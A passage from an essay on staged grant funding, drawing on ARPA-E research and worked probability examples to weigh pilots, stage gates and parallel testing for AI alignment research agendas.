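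Public research agencies usually leave a grant alone once they have made it. An exception is ARPA-E, the American agency for high-risk energy research, whose programme directors can end a project, cut its budget, or give it more money or time. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, studied its internal records and found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results, such as publications, than projects planned from the start at about the same final size. This is consistent with staff cutting the weaker projects, though the disruption may also have reduced output.

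Being able to stop may also let a funder take bigger risks at the start. In a later paper, Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's directors tended to fund proposals that divided expert reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term performance. A proposal that divides reviewers is a good candidate for a small first grant, because the first results are likely to show which side was right, and the funder loses little if the sceptics were. An alignment funder could make such a grant for work on verifiable AI architectures, which divide experts.

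An ARPA-E project usually aims at a device whose cost or efficiency staff can measure. A drug that poisons patients is also a clear failure, and safety problems accounted for more than half of the projects that AstraZeneca ended in its original review. Few alignment projects fail that clearly. A funder can partly compensate with a stage gate, a set point at which a project must show a stated result to receive more money. For a new interpretability tool, that result might be beating a linear probe on models the team has never seen, a comparison that came late for sparse autoencoders. The funder and the team should agree on the required result before the grant starts, because either might try to explain away a disappointing result later.

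### Theory, job security and short timelines

Gates work worst for slow theoretical research. A mathematical agenda might have a 20% chance of eventually succeeding. If it will succeed, it has a 25% chance of producing a clear result in its first year, and if it will fail, it has a 5% chance of appearing to produce one. If no result appears that year, the chance of success falls only to 16.5%. A funder that treated that year like a failure in the 80% accurate pilot would put the chance at 6% and cancel the agenda.

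Mathematical research benefits from a longer first grant and from renewal conditions that fit the work, such as proving a simpler case or finding a counterexample that rules out a tempting approach. But these conditions test whether the mathematics is sound, not whether it will make an AI system safer. MIRI's logical induction would have met almost any reasonable condition in 2016, but it did not lead to a usable method.

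Staged funding is also hard on researchers. If a team must pass three yearly reviews, with an even chance at each, it has a one-in-eight chance of still being funded after the third. Good researchers may prefer a salaried job at an AI company, or choose a project that is certain to show results within a year. The option to continue is then worth less, because the team may have left before the funder can use it. A small nonprofit with one agenda is in the same position as Xconomy's start-ups, and has a strong incentive to present a weak result as a promising one.

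A funder can reduce this problem by separating the project's future from the researchers'. In the first example, 68% of pilots end in a refusal. Promising every team another $250,000 if it is refused, to wind down or start on a different agenda, would cost an average of $170,000 per pilot, against a net gain of $2.7 million. Teams would then have much less to lose by reporting failure honestly.

Short AI timelines weaken the case for waiting. If a pilot takes a year, AI might advance past the point where the agenda could help before the pilot ends. For the agenda with a 40% chance of working, a 15% chance of being too late would cancel the pilot's $1.9 million gain. A funder who thinks the risk is higher than that should make the full grant immediately. Without a pilot, the funder would reject the agenda with a 20% chance of working, so piloting it remains worthwhile until the risk of being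 too late reaches about 42%. Pilots that take days rather than a year, such as those that AI agents can now run, avoid most of this risk.

Deadlines also favour testing agendas in parallel. Suppose each test takes two years and has an independent 30% chance of success. A funder with four years left can test two agendas in sequence, with a 51% chance that at least one works. Testing four at once raises that chance to 76%. Testing two, and then another two if both fail, also gives 76% and takes an average of about three tests instead of four, but the second pair would not finish until the end of the four years. With only two years left, a funder who wants a 76% chance has to start all four tests immediately, which requires four capable teams to be available at the same time.
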